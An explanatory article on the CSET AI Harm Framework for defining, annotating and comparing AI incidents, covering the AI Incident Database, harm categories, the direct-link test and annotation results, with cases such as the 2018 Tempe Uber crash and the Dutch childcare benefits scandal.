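# The CSET AI Harm Framework for recording and comparing AI incidents

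## Why incident records were hard to compare

The CSET AI Harm Framework is a method for deciding whether an event counts as harm from artificial intelligence (AI), and for recording it so that other people can compare it with their own records. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) introduced it in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Frase led CSET's research on AI assessment at the time, and Hoffmann was a research fellow on the same team.

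The CSET AI Harm Framework was written for people who collect or study AI incidents. An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system contributed to harming someone or something, or nearly did. These incidents vary widely. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists both a delivery robot that reportedly crashed into a Chicago bus shelter after failing to detect the glass and a father in Somerset who reportedly lost £140,000 to a cryptocurrency scam that used a deepfake of a television personality.

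### The AI Incident Database

CSET's researchers worked on the AI Incident Database (AIID), which is free and public. Sean McGregor, the machine-learning researcher who started it, took the idea from industries like aviation, which use databases of their failures to improve safety. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, he argued that AI companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because the field had no shared record of them. The Partnership on AI, an association of technology companies and non-profit groups, opened the database to the public in November 2020. The Responsible AI Collaborative, an organisation dedicated to the database, runs it today, and the database's *About* page lists Frase as one of three voting members of the board.

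The incident records come from public reports, mostly news stories, with some court filings, academic papers and official statements. Anyone can submit a report. If the event it describes is already in the database, an editor files the report under that event's incident number. Otherwise, the editor opens a new number and writes a short summary. Reports of later developments, such as a lawsuit two years later or a regulator's response, normally go under the original number.

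*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. The harm is "alleged" because the database's editors record what public sources claim without ruling on whether each claim is true. It counts as a near harm if a bank employee stops a customer who is about to send money to a voice-cloning scammer, but usually not if a chatbot gives a wrong answer that nobody relies on. The editors use a separate category, "issues", for hazards that have not yet led to a harm or near harm.

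The AI Incident Database (AIID) groups articles under incident numbers, which works well for reading about a case but poorly for counting cases. To count them, someone has to read the articles and answer the same questions about every case: what kind of harm occurred, in which sector, and whether anyone died. A fixed set of such questions and permitted answers is a taxonomy, and answering them is called annotation. AIID's editors chose not to impose a single taxonomy because, as McGregor (2021) wrote in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, reasonable people will classify an incident differently. Outside groups may instead contribute their own. AIID's *List of taxonomies* now has three in use: one from CSET, one on the technical causes of failure, and one from a repository of AI risks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The contributors, not AIID, are responsible for them.

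In June 2023, just before the framework came out, AIID held more than 540 incidents and more than 2,500 reports. It has roughly tripled since. In September 2026 the newest entry on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was incident 1697, with report 7977 behind it. (These are serial numbers, and editors sometimes retire duplicates, so the true counts may be a little lower.)

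### Rising counts, different totals

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) is another collection that covers much of the same ground, though its name suggests that it also includes ordinary algorithms and public controversies. Hoffmann and Frase compared the two collections in 2023. Both showed a steep rise in incidents over recent years, but their totals differed substantially. The paper gives no figures, so a reader cannot judge how large the gap was. Its likely but untested explanation is that the two collections define and interpret AI harm differently and gather their reports by different methods.

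Incident totals can differ widely between databases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that it describes as automated, with software finding the news coverage, whereas AIID relies on human editors. In September 2026 the OECD monitor showed about 17,048 incidents and hazards, ten times AIID's highest incident number. The difference does not show that the OECD found ten times as much harm, because its total includes hazards, which AIID's editors keep out of the incident list. There is also no reason to expect software and a human editor to agree on what counts as a single event.

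Editors who agree about what counts as harm can still disagree about how many incidents to record. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) uses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example. Dutch authorities, relying in part on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. AIID records the whole affair as one incident. Another editor could defend recording one incident per family, which would add thousands to the total even though no more people were harmed. The start date is also unclear, because nobody can say exactly when the faulty component entered the process. Popular products raise the same counting problem. A chatbot with millions of users can make much the same error thousands of times, and the editors of each collection need a rule for whether that is one incident or many.

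Incident records also depend on who looked for incidents and where. AIID's editors added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, many of them from Kosovo. Atherton, the lead editor, had noticed reports of manipulated media around the country's election, so he read the local press and worked backwards through earlier cases. He warns readers not to take the cluster as a measure of how often such harm occurs there. A comparison of AIID's Kosovo entries with another collection's would partly reflect where one editor chose to look.

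The difficulty of comparing records matters because people do more than browse these collections. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, counts central banks and intergovernmental organisations among those who rely on AIID. Hoffmann and Frase worry that analysts who start from different collections will reach recommendations that nobody can compare, and that they may not be able to find out why they disagree.

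### From the first taxonomy to the framework

CSET had already tried to organize AIID's contents with a first taxonomy, which appeared on the site in July 2021. Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of CSET worked on it with McGregor and others. A changing group of Georgetown students annotated 100 incidents, which are still public.

One field in those records was for whether an incident had caused harm or had been a near miss, which was often hard to determine. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, annotators marked 41 incidents as harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as "unclear/unknown". On the severity scale, "severe" covered both cases in which a small number of people were gravely injured or killed and cases in which they almost were. Anyone who wanted to count actual injuries could not separate the two using that field alone.

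Hoffmann and Frase based the framework on this kind of experience. They describe how the team spent a year annotating about 100 AIID incidents, learning how varied and awkward real cases are, working out which elements an AI harm must have, and repeatedly revising the definitions. CSET also talked with outside organisations that were working on how to describe and track AI harm, including the Responsible AI Collaborative; the OECD; the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets measurement standards for the US government; MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for US agencies and maintains the standard public catalogue of cybersecurity flaws; and ORCAA, a firm that audits algorithms. CSET matched its terms to theirs where it could.

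### A shared core that each user fills in

Hoffmann and Frase decided against making records compatible by requiring everybody to use one standard with one set of definitions. What people regard as harm depends on local law, social norms and a community's experience, so a single set of definitions would suit some users and not others. There is also no agreed definition of AI to build on. Sources also differ in what they contain. A newspaper story rarely explains how a system was built, while a company's internal log might.

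The CSET AI Harm Framework fixes the structure of AI harm but leaves most of the content open. Every AI harm must involve an entity that suffered or could have suffered harm, an AI system, and a direct link between the two. Each user decides and writes down what counts as an entity, an injury or AI. Users need these definitions before they can annotate incidents, and the framework with definitions added is a taxonomy. CSET made one for AIID, called the CSET AI Harm Taxonomy, and published it with the framework as a worked example.

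Because the framework is flexible, two organisations can both follow it faithfully and still count different things. Hoffmann and Frase rely on documentation to address this. If each user states which parts of the core it kept, which it dropped and how it defined the rest, outsiders can see where two sets of records are compatible.

The CSET AI Harm Framework can be customised in six steps. Suppose a city transport agency wants to track harm from the delivery robots on its pavements.

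1. The agency reviews the reports it has and decides what it wants to learn from them. Complaints from the public will probably give the time and place of an accident and very little about the robot's software, so there is no point in planning a study of software faults. (An agency that collects its own data from scratch will discover such limits only gradually, and for that case Hoffmann and Frase advise many quick rounds through the steps.)
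2. It defines its terms. It has to say what it means by AI and by a direct link, and whether "injury" includes a scraped knee. It also lists any further facts that it wants from each report, such as the weather. Hoffmann and Frase recommend borrowing widely accepted definitions wherever they exist, because two users who borrow the same one have nothing to reconcile later.
3. It changes the structure to fit, by adding, merging or removing categories. Robots that block tram tracks make people late, so this agency adds "delay" as a kind of harm. The paper has a similar example, a vehicle repair depot that treats lost time as a harm in its own right.
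4. It writes all of this down, together with typical cases and borderline ones.
5. It tries the result on a representative batch of reports, looks at what went wrong, and tightens the definitions and the guidance for annotators.
6. It goes round again.

The fourth step makes comparison possible. It is also the easiest to skimp on, because the agency can use its own records well without it and the benefit goes mainly to people outside the agency.

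### Mapping one version to another

Suppose an insurer has built its own version, and both organisations read the same ten reports, each about a different event. The agency counts any injury, however slight, and treats only machine-learning systems as AI. The insurer counts an injury only if the person needed medical treatment, has no category for delay, and also counts robots that only follow fixed rules as AI.

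| Events in the ten reports | Transport agency | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 scraped knees, machine-learning robots | Injury | No record |
| 2 broken bones, machine-learning robots | Injury | Injury |
| 1 blocked tram, operator paid refunds, machine-learning robot | Delay | Financial loss |
| 1 blocked tram, no money lost, machine-learning robot | Delay | No record |
| 2 broken bones, robots that follow fixed rules | No record | Injury |
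| **Total** | **8** | **5** |

Someone who saw only the totals would have two numbers and no explanation of the difference, like a reader of AIID and AIAAIC in 2023. With the written definitions, the injuries are easy to reconcile, provided that both organisations recorded a little more than they needed. If the agency recorded who had medical treatment, the four scraped knees can come off its list. If the insurer recorded what kind of software each robot ran, the two injuries involving rule-following robots can come off its list too. Both lists then contain the same two injuries.

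The delays are harder to compare. The insurer filed one blocked tram under financial loss because the operator paid refunds. The agency filed both trams under delay and did not record refunds, because it was not concerned with money. It is impossible to tell from the agency's records alone which of its two delays matches the insurer's one loss. Hoffmann and Frase point out that lost time often means lost money, and that either label may be right depending on the user's purpose. This advice is sensible for a single organisation, but two organisations can follow it carefully and still end up with categories that do not match.

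The insurer's records can't be converted into the agency's, because the insurer never recorded the scraped knees. Somebody would have to reread the reports to find them. In practice, two versions can be compared only on what both recorded, which tends to mean using the narrower definition on every point and ending up with fewer incidents than either started with. Under the AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), a new taxonomy should "ideally" be mappable to the other major ones, which suggests that the database's managers regard this compatibility as desirable more than essential.

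The example also makes comparison easier than it would be in practice, because both organisations read the same ten reports. Real collections differ in what their editors or software found. Hoffmann and Frase ask users to document their sources and the limits of those sources, which would alert a reader to this difference but would not show which events the other collection had missed.

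## How the framework decides what counts as an AI harm

Hoffmann and Frase build their definition of an AI harm from four elements. There must be:

1. an entity that experienced
2. a harm event or a harm issue (roughly, harm that happened or harm that could have)
3. with a direct link to the behaviour of
4. an AI system.

If any element is missing, the event is not an AI harm, however bad it was. Not every incident in the AI Incident Database has all the elements, according to a notice on the database's *CSETv1 Charts* page.

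### The entity

An entity is a person, place or thing. It can be one patient, a company, a bridge, a government agency, the natural environment or even an AI system. CSET gives the example of attackers who take over the AI in a self-driving car and crash the car into a building. The attackers have harmed the AI, which has in turn harmed the building.

Hoffmann and Frase include the harmed entity as an element because harm is unlikely without something to suffer it. They don't specify how precisely a user must identify that entity. A strict user could require a named entity, such as "Georgetown University" rather than "a university". That would make records easy to check but exclude many discrimination cases, in which the reports describe a group without naming anyone.

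CSET's own taxonomy sets two thresholds for identifying who was harmed. For physical or financial harm, the victim has to be identifiable in principle. Annotators do not need a name as long as somebody could find out who the victim was, according to the instructions on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. For discrimination and similar harms, annotators only need to describe the group, even as loosely as "Twitter users". One of Hoffmann and Frase's examples is Google's advertising system, which showed ads for criminal-record checks more often on searches for names associated with Black people. The affected group is clear in this case even though nobody could list everyone in it.

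### Tangible and intangible harm

Every harm in the framework is either tangible or intangible. Tangible harm is material, such as a broken arm or lost wages, and a third party can observe it and verify with certainty that it occurred. Intangible harm usually cannot be observed directly, though its causes and effects often can. In Hoffmann and Frase's example, a child sees a violent video on YouTube. An adult in the room can see the video and the child's tears but not the harm itself, which could occur even if the child never cried.

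| Kind of harm | Categories that Hoffmann and Frase suggest |
|---|---|
| Tangible | Harm to physical health or safety, including death; financial loss; damage to property, infrastructure or the environment; other |
| Intangible | Detrimental content, such as misinformation or hate speech; bias and differential treatment; violations of human or civil rights; harm to democratic norms; infringement of privacy; other |

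The list of intangible harms contains those that CSET's annotators came across while reading incidents, and is not based on a deep theory. It leaves out psychological and reputational harm, which users can add.

The framework separates tangible from intangible harm because people agree more readily about tangible harm. CSET's annotators identified deaths most consistently and disagreed more often over whether an intangible harm had occurred. Courts disagree too, and Hoffmann and Frase note that ideas of what counts as harm from libel vary so much that claimants look for the most favourable country in which to sue. Keeping tangible harms separate gives organisations a set of records they should be able to count the same way, even if they disagree about other harms. The separation isn't based on severity, since a scraped knee can be tangible while the loss of a civil right is intangible.

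The Scottish football camera incident is a good test of how much the framework determines by itself. In October 2020, Inverness Caledonian Thistle streamed a home match against Ayr United using an automatic camera that was supposed to follow the ball but kept following a linesman's bald head. Hoffmann and Frase describe the error as continuous, but STV News' *Camera confuses linesman's bald head for ball during match* (2020) reports that it was intermittent and that supporters missed some of the action.

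Three of the elements are easy to find. The supporters and the linesman are entities, the camera ran on AI, and a camera that tracked the ball would have shown the match. It is harder to decide whether anyone suffered harm. Some people would call it an inconvenience, as Hoffmann and Frase say, while others would argue that the fans or the linesman suffered emotional distress, an intangible harm. There may also be a tangible harm. Some of the viewers were pay-per-view customers, according to PetaPixel's *AI Tracking Camera Mistakes Referee's Bald Head for a Soccer Ball* (2020), and they could reasonably complain that they had paid to watch a match and were shown the linesman's head for part of it. The framework allows a user with a category for psychological harm and a low threshold to record the match, and a user interested only in injuries and proven losses to leave it out.

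The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved both tangible and intangible harm. The tax authority stopped payments to families it had wrongly accused, and many fell into debt, which is a tangible harm because it is a financial loss. Its risk model also treated nationality as a sign of risk, which is differential treatment and therefore an intangible harm. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) traces this discrimination to the design of the system the authority introduced in 2013.

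These two harms could affect different people. A family with only Dutch nationality could lose its benefits without suffering discrimination by nationality, while a foreign family could get a worse risk score because of its nationality but never face an investigation. If an annotator records both harms under one incident number, the record does not show who suffered which harm.

Some of the damage in the Dutch case is also hard to classify. Paeth and colleagues point out that many of the children ended up in foster care. Anyone can verify a foster placement, so it looks tangible, but it is not an injury, a financial loss or property damage. A user would probably have to record it as a rights violation, which is on the intangible list, or as "other". In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) cite Hoffmann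 and Frase when they warn that tangible and intangible effects are harder to tell apart than they seem.

### Harm events and harm issues

A harm event is a case in which harm definitely occurred. A harm issue is a case in which harm did not occur, but there was a reasonable probability that it could have. Hoffmann and Frase want users to track both. Events provide evidence of how well existing safeguards work and sometimes reveal harms that nobody expected. Issues give developers a chance to fix a problem before it hurts someone. The framework gives no figure for a "reasonable" probability, so users have to decide for themselves what qualifies.

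Snow-blindness in self-driving cars is one of the paper's examples of a harm issue, and it counts even if nobody crashes. In bad weather, the car's sensors collect poorer data and the AI's output gets worse, which makes lanes and obstacles hard to detect. When Hoffmann and Frase wrote in 2023, fully self-driving cars were still largely confined to testing or controlled environments, though semi-autonomous cars were already driving in all kinds of weather. Waymo now offers the public driverless rides in 14 cities, including Denver, where it snows. To prepare for snow, the company drove tens of thousands of miles in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, according to Waymo's *Creating an all weather driver* (2025).

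Driverless cars' snow-blindness would get the same label today as in 2023, although many more people now ride in the cars and the cars have had more training in snow. The label records only that harm is possible, not how likely it is or how many people it could affect. Hoffmann and Frase planned to add severity and spread in later work.

Users can divide harm issues further, and CSET's taxonomy has a separate level for near-misses. CSET has also sorted potential harms by the strength of the evidence for them. A "probable" harm involves an AI system already in use and people who are exposed to it now. An "implied" harm has indirect evidence behind it. In CSET's example, researchers trained an AI on commonly used data to diagnose patients from X-rays and found that it missed illness more often in some groups, but they did not test any system in use at hospitals. A "speculative" harm, such as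 an American AI launching nuclear weapons by accident, depends on a system that does not exist. A speculative harm seems unable to pass the four-part test, since it has neither an AI system nor anyone exposed to one.

CSET and AIID use the word "issue" differently. In CSET's framework, a near-miss is a type of harm issue, whereas AIID's editors file it as an incident. For example, a self-driving Uber ran a red light and nearly hit another car.

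### The direct link

A harm counts as an AI harm only if it would not have occurred had the AI system been absent or behaved differently. The AI does not have to be the only cause, and Hoffmann and Frase deliberately leave open how it contributes. The system may fail, its operator may make a mistake, someone may use it to hurt people, or it may work exactly as intended and still do harm.

The Delhi metro crash of December 2017 fails this test. A train designed to run without a driver rolled backwards down a ramp at a depot and broke through a wall, days before the prime minister was due to open the line. It was an obvious story about a driverless train going wrong. But the metro corporation said that staff had been driving the train manually to have it washed, and that the maintenance team had not checked its brakes, according to Scroll.in's *Delhi Metro authority suspends four employees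 after unmanned train crashes through depot*. Without the AI, the train would still have rolled into the wall. (This is the operator's own account, and the operator had an interest in clearing its driverless technology.)

Hoffmann and Frase do not count the crash as an AI harm, but it is still in the AI Incident Database (AIID). On the database's *Incident 31* page, an automated classification under the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) taxonomy lists a human as the main cause, yet files the crash under AI systems that lack capability or robustness. Searching that category for unreliable AI would therefore return a crash involving a train with bad brakes.

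The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 counts as an AI harm. An Uber test car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Its design ruled out emergency braking and relied on the human operator to step in. The operator was looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before impact.

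The NTSB named the distracted operator as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and the state's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors. Hoffmann and Frase call the death an AI harm because the AI struggled to recognise jaywalkers as pedestrians. Both can be right, because either the AI or the operator could probably have prevented the death. The car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour and was roughly 100 metres away when it first detected the woman. If it had recognised her then, it would probably have had room to slow down. An attentive operator would probably have saved her too. Several causes can each have a direct link to the same harm, so finding such a link does not determine who is to blame.

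In their summary of the paper, Hoffmann and Frase write that an AI hiring tool that recommends candidates by name "is to blame" if it leads to discrimination, whereas a phone with an AI assistant is not "at fault" if a child accidentally rings an expensive number. These examples explain the link between an AI system and a harm well, but the language of fault is misleading because a system can be essential to a harm without having malfunctioned.

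Deepfake pornography shows that AI can cause harm without malfunctioning. The software does what the user wants, which is to produce a realistic sexual image of someone who never agreed to it. The victim's reputation and mental health suffer, and this harm would not have occurred without the image. Hoffmann and Frase describe this as misuse by the user. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) later distinguished misuse, which means using a tool against its developer's intentions, from harm by design, which includes apps built to "nudify" people. Hoffmann also describes harm that nobody intends. Starbucks used a scheduling algorithm to match shifts to expected customers, and it left workers with unpredictable hours and incomes even though it worked as intended.

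### Knowing what would have happened otherwise

Paeth and colleagues, who include Frase, raise a problem with the direct link. It may be impossible to know whether a harm would have occurred without the AI, because that would mean knowing the outcome of something that never happened.

Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a set of questions and answers about its investigation, describes the risk model as a small but important part of the Dutch scandal. To know whether a particular family would have escaped without the model, one would need the family's risk score and some way of knowing whom officials would have investigated without any scores. It is much easier to be confident that the model put foreign applicants as a group at greater risk than that it changed what happened to any one family.

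Deepfakes raise a slightly different problem, since a determined abuser could have faked the picture with ordinary photo-editing software. The sensible reading is that the test covers the harm this particular image caused, regardless of what the abuser might have done instead. Users would do well to record this reading, because otherwise almost any misuse of AI could fail the test.

Paeth and colleagues reply that investigators of aviation and cybersecurity incidents work with similar uncertainty. Annotators can deal with it by recording it. In the taxonomy of technical failures that AIID also hosts, they label each cause as known or only potential, and can revise the label later. CSET's annotators can answer the question about the link with "yes", "no" or "maybe".

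This is a good reply for someone who reads the records one at a time, but it helps less with totals, because the analyst still has to decide how to count the maybes. The comparison with aviation is also a little generous, because investigators of the Uber crash had the car's data and a video of the operator, whereas AIID's annotators usually have news stories. Paeth and colleagues accept that even a developer may lack adequate logs.

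CSET's annotators also used a looser test than the one in the paper. The paper requires that the harm "would not have occurred" without the AI's behaviour, while the annotation instructions require only that it "may not have occurred" if the technology had acted differently. The harm to most of the Dutch families would easily meet the looser test, but for many of them it is doubtful that it would meet the stricter one. Annotators can apply the looser test from a newspaper article, which is probably necessary, but CSET's records can therefore include cases that the published definition would exclude.

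### The AI system

Hoffmann and Frase count a harm as an AI harm only if it involves an AI system, but they let each user define AI because existing definitions are hard to apply to incidents. Governments often keep their definitions vague to avoid excluding a technology by accident. Academic definitions tend to depend on how a system works, which public reports often do not explain.

Whether a case counts as an AI harm can depend entirely on how the framework's user defines AI. For decades, doctors estimated kidney function with a formula that included an adjustment for race. It underestimated the risk to Black patients and probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people. The case includes harm, victims and a direct link to the formula, but CSET does not count it as an AI harm because its definition of AI excludes fixed formulas. An organisation with a broader definition that includes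 them would count it. The Dutch risk model is easier to classify as AI because Amnesty describes it as a self-learning algorithm.

### Harms with no clear victim or date

The four-part definition works best when someone was harmed on a particular day. Paeth and colleagues point out that some harms are spread over thousands of people and may not be visible in any one of them. Their example is a report that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to the users who most doubted the election. The recommendations may have harmed political life, though it is unclear whether they harmed any individual viewer. Hoffmann gives other examples, including AI's energy use, students' overreliance on AI and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. Hoffmann thinks these deserve study but leaves them out of the 2025 analysis because they rarely appear as separate incidents.

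A loose reading of the framework covers some of this. A user could record the YouTube case, since a group can be an entity and harm to democratic norms is one of the suggested categories. But the direct link would be weak, because nobody knows what those viewers would have believed otherwise. Energy use is even harder to record because, although pollution is a tangible harm to the environment, it is usually impossible to tell which AI system caused which part of it, or when.

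A diffuse harm sometimes becomes recordable once somebody measures it. Hoffmann describes an evaluation of ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system that Chicago's police began using in 2016. Over the next six years, its alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day. The evaluation found that officers became slower to reach people who had called 911 and less likely to make an arrest. No single caller could have proved that ShotSpotter caused the delay, but together the callers are an identifiable group, with evidence of harm and a link to a particular system.

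For something like job losses, employment statistics will be more useful than any list of incidents. People might mistake incident counts for a measure of all the harm AI does. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates the severity of AIID's incidents using categories based largely on CSET's, comes with a warning that it does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as worker displacement. A policymaker who relied on incident records alone could miss a slow loss of jobs across a whole industry.

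## How CSET annotated real incidents and what it found

Between June 2022 and June 2024, CSET applied the framework to incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID). It used its own version, the CSET AI Harm Taxonomy, which AIID labels CSETv1. The taxonomy keeps the framework's suggested kinds of tangible harm and sets low thresholds for them. For example, scraped skin counts as an injury, and a bridge counts as damaged if it works less well than before. CSET made bigger changes to the levels of harm and the list of intangible harms.

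### Near-misses

CSET added a level for near-misses, in which tangible harm would have occurred but for luck, randomness or an unusual intervention. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a self-driving car whose AI fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle.

| What happens when the car runs the light | Level |
|---|---|
| It hits and injures a pedestrian | Harm event |
| A pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second | Near-miss |
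| Nobody is near the junction | Harm issue |

The AI makes the same mistake in all three cases, so an engineer measuring how often the software misses red lights should count all of them. Someone counting injuries should count only the collision.

People could disagree about what counts as an "unusual intervention". Many test cars carry an operator whose job is to brake when the software fails. If the operator brakes in time, the intervention is arguably normal, and the case would then be a harm issue even though the car came just as close to hitting someone.

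A real incident can also include more than one of these outcomes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 8* page groups Uber's 2016 red-light near-miss with other reports about the company's tests in San Francisco, and one headline on the page mentions six missed red lights. Some of those junctions may have been empty, but an annotator can give only one harm level to the whole group.

### Fewer kinds of intangible harm

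The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy has three categories of intangible harm: detrimental content, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and harm to rights, civil liberties or democratic norms. CSET chose them because they came up often in AIID, interested policymakers and were relatively easy to assess. Discrimination can violate civil rights, but CSET gave it its own category to study bias separately.

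The framework has no category for privacy violations or psychological harm, though annotators can record some of these cases under another category. Deepfake pornography, for instance, counts as detrimental content. Hoffmann and Frase also mention researchers who extracted pictures of people from image generators trained on those pictures. An annotator could record this only by treating the possible loss of privacy as a rights violation.

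CSET's annotators did not separate intangible harm that occurred from intangible harm that might have. Hoffmann and Frase explain that the two are hard to tell apart and that AIID's reports often lack the detail needed to do so. This is reasonable given the poor sources, but it means that a hiring tool that rejected women and one that only might have rejected them can both get a "yes" for intangible harm. The category for detrimental content is even looser, because CSET acknowledges in its instructions that such content is often harmless in itself and can lead to harm later.

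CSET's stricter threshold for identifying the victims of tangible harm can also mean that only some of the harms in a single case count. Google's criminal-record ads harmed a group that can be described, which is enough for intangible harm. If people also lost jobs because of the ads, the lost wages would count as tangible harm only if those people could in principle be identified.

### Testing the definition of AI

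CSET defines AI as the ability of machines to learn and to perform functions that typically require human intelligence. The definition covers machine learning and other modern techniques. It excludes traditional automation and statistical, rule-based and theoretically derived algorithms.

The race-adjusted kidney formula shows what this leaves out. Doctors estimate kidney function partly from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and a high level usually means the kidneys are working badly. WHYY's *How a clinical tool meant to predict kidney function* explains that researchers found higher creatinine in Black study participants than in white participants with the same measured kidney function, so they added a multiplier that raised the estimate for Black patients. If the multiplier raises the estimate too far, a patient looks healthier than they are and may get treatment late.

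The AI Incident Database's *Incident 79* page covers the formula. CSET's annotator wrote "There is no AI" in the notes, but the same record has a "yes" for intangible harm. The two entries are consistent because annotators answer the intangible harm question without considering whether AI was involved. However, a researcher who counted every "yes" as an AI harm would include a formula that CSET had ruled out.

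The exclusion is defensible if the purpose is to study modern AI, but the distinction is less clear than it seems. Researchers fitted the kidney formula to patient data, which is also how machine-learning models get their parameters. If a hospital replaced the formula with a machine-learning model that made the same adjustment for race, patients would suffer the same harm, and CSET would count it.

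The Boeing 737 Max crashes are harder to classify. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data caused an automated system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Hoffmann and Frase use the crashes as an example of tangible harm involving an "algorithmic system", a broader term than AI.

CSET's annotators were unsure whether MCAS was AI. Their note on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 3* page says it is unclear whether the system used machine learning or other contemporary methods "instead of sophisticated rules". The page does not show the final harm level. The annotators probably marked it "unclear" or left it blank, because CSET told them to write a note in either case, but they could also write one to justify a definite answer. A later contributor to the page quotes accident investigators, who say MCAS switches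 on when the aircraft's angle passes a threshold. That sounds like a fixed rule, and if so, CSET's definition would exclude the crashes.

The OECD's incident monitor treats MCAS as AI. Its AI-generated explanation in *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) is that MCAS makes automated decisions based on sensor data. By that reasoning, much ordinary automation would also be AI.

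These choices greatly affect any count of deaths. An analyst who followed the OECD's reasoning would add 346 deaths to the total for AI, and one who applied CSET's definition strictly would add none. A third might add 189, because AIID's description of the incident mentions only the people who died in the first crash, and the second crash is listed lower down as an unreviewed "variant".

### One incident through the fields

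The 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, is a fairly clear case to follow through the form. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 4* page shows CSET's answers only for the date and intangible harm, so the other answers below come from applying the database's published field definitions to the facts.

1. **Setting.** Annotators begin with eight questions about the domain. The system could affect physical objects, because it was a car. It was not used for entertainment, the incident was not about a study of data, and Uber had not yet deployed the system or sold it to users. The remaining four questions are about tests. This was a test by the developer in operational conditions, on a public road, so one answer is "yes" and three are "no".
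2. **Expected harm.** Annotators use those eight answers to judge whether harm could be expected in such a setting. With a test car in public traffic, it could.
3. **Tangible harm.** A woman died, so tangible harm occurred. Annotators ignore the role of AI at this point.
4. **AI system.** The car's self-driving software qualifies.
5. **Direct link.** Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, report that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. The woman might have lived if the car had behaved differently, so the answer is "yes".
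6. **Identifiable victim.** She was Elaine Herzberg, aged 49.
7. **Harm level.** Annotators combine the answers about harm, AI, the link and the victim. The death is a tangible AI harm event.

Annotators then follow a similar sequence for intangible harm. They consider access to public services, rights, detrimental content and differential treatment, and whether there is a describable group of victims. CSET answered "no" for the Tempe crash.

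Other fields record the circumstances, including the sector, the number of deaths and injuries, and how independently the AI was operating. The Tempe crash is hard to classify by independence because two descriptions of the middle level differ. The field definition places a system at that level if a human "can observe and override" it, which the operator in Tempe could. AIID's page of charts describes that level as having a human who "actively observes" the system. The operator was looking down towards her phone, so under this wording the crash might belong with fully independent systems.

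The published instructions also appear to contain a copying error. For a developer's test in operational conditions, the instructions are for annotators to answer "yes" if the test took place in controlled conditions, and "no" if it took place in controlled conditions. The intended meaning is obvious from the question, and annotators probably followed it, but anyone who reuses the form should correct the error first.

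Splitting the judgement into small questions makes the records easier to reuse. The question about the direct link refers to "the technology" rather than AI, so annotators can answer "yes" for the kidney formula. An organisation that counts formulas as AI could change the answer about AI, keep the other answers and work out the harm level again, which it could not do from a single "not an AI harm" label.

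### How much the annotators agreed

Two annotators classified each incident independently. Other people then reviewed their answers, and CSET checked a random selection before publication. The AI Incident Database asks readers to report any remaining mistakes. Hoffmann and Frase thank five annotators by name, and the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page has separate fields for a third annotator, so the same two people may not have classified every incident.

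Careful reading sometimes made CSET's annotations more accurate than AIID's own data. For example, AIID dates the first Boeing crash to 27 October 2018, while CSET's record gives the correct date, 29 October.

CSET designed the taxonomy partly to reduce disagreement between annotators. Paeth and colleagues report that repeatedly revising the definitions, examples and procedures helped, as did the questions about the setting, which focused annotators on essential details. Some disagreement remained, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experiences. They were still especially uncertain about intangible harm.

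This account is believable, and Frase, who led the work, co-wrote it. But neither it nor the 2023 paper includes an agreement statistic, so readers can't tell how much disagreement fell. Results for each field would also help, because annotators could agree about deaths and still disagree about discrimination.

Even a simple percentage of agreement could mislead. If two annotators each answered "no" to a question for 90 per cent of incidents, chosen at random, they would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so agreement of 85 per cent would be barely better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. In this example, 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.17.

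Such a figure is still needed even with the review process, because two people can settle a disagreement and publish one answer when another organisation using the same instructions might have settled it the other way.

### What the counts show

The AI Incident Database publishes two sets of counts from CSETv1, one for all annotated incidents and one for those that meet CSET's definition of AI harm. The table gives some of the larger categories.

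| Category | All annotated incidents | Meeting the AI harm definition | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sector** | | | |
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 | 72% |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 | 54% |
| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Education | 15 | 6 | 40% |
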